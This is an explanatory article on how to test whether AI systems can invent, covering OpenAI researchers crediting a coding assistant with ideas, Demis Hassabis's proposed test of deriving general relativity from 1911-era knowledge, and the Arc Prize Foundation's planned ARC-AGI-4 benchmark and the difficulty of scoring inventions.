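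Infobae reports that some researchers at OpenAI have begun to credit AI with contributing to their ideas. The researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra attributed every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another reported having the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still attributed all their ideas to people. These accounts rely on memory, and people tend to remember their own contributions best. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last much longer.

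Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious test. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he would ask whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Testers would not need to keep the answer secret, because the system would have seen nothing written after 1911. They could repeat the test with other dates and discoveries.

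The test would be difficult to carry out well. Only a tiny part of the text that modern models train on is that old, so a model might fail because it had read too little to reason well about anything. A modern preface or a wrongly dated scan could also give the model later knowledge. The wording of the question matters even more. Much of Einstein's achievement lay in deciding to think about gravity and acceleration together, and a tester who asks for a theory connecting them has already supplied that part. Success with a vague question would be very strong evidence of invention, whereas success with a precise one would look more like the mathematics that AI already does.

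The foundation has chosen the same area for its next benchmark. By April 2026, a month after ARC-AGI-3 came out, it was recruiting an engineer to lead ARC-AGI-4, according to onpagenews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026). Faisal reports that it plans to release the new version in the first quarter of 2027 and to aim it at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. ARC Prize has also said it is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

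ARC has been persuasive because nobody can dispute whether an answer is right, but inventions are harder to score. If the designers specify in advance what a good invention must achieve, software can score it, but the task then becomes another checkable problem, and companies can train on imitations of it. If people judge the inventions, they can reward ideas the designers never imagined, but the scores will depend on the judges' taste and cost far more to produce. Epoch AI's approach lies between the two, since it measures a gain regardless of its source. ARC-AGI-4 could do something similar with, for example, a game that has no highest score. Even if a system beat every person who had played the game, the foundation would still have to decide whether it had won with a new idea or with a great deal of practice.
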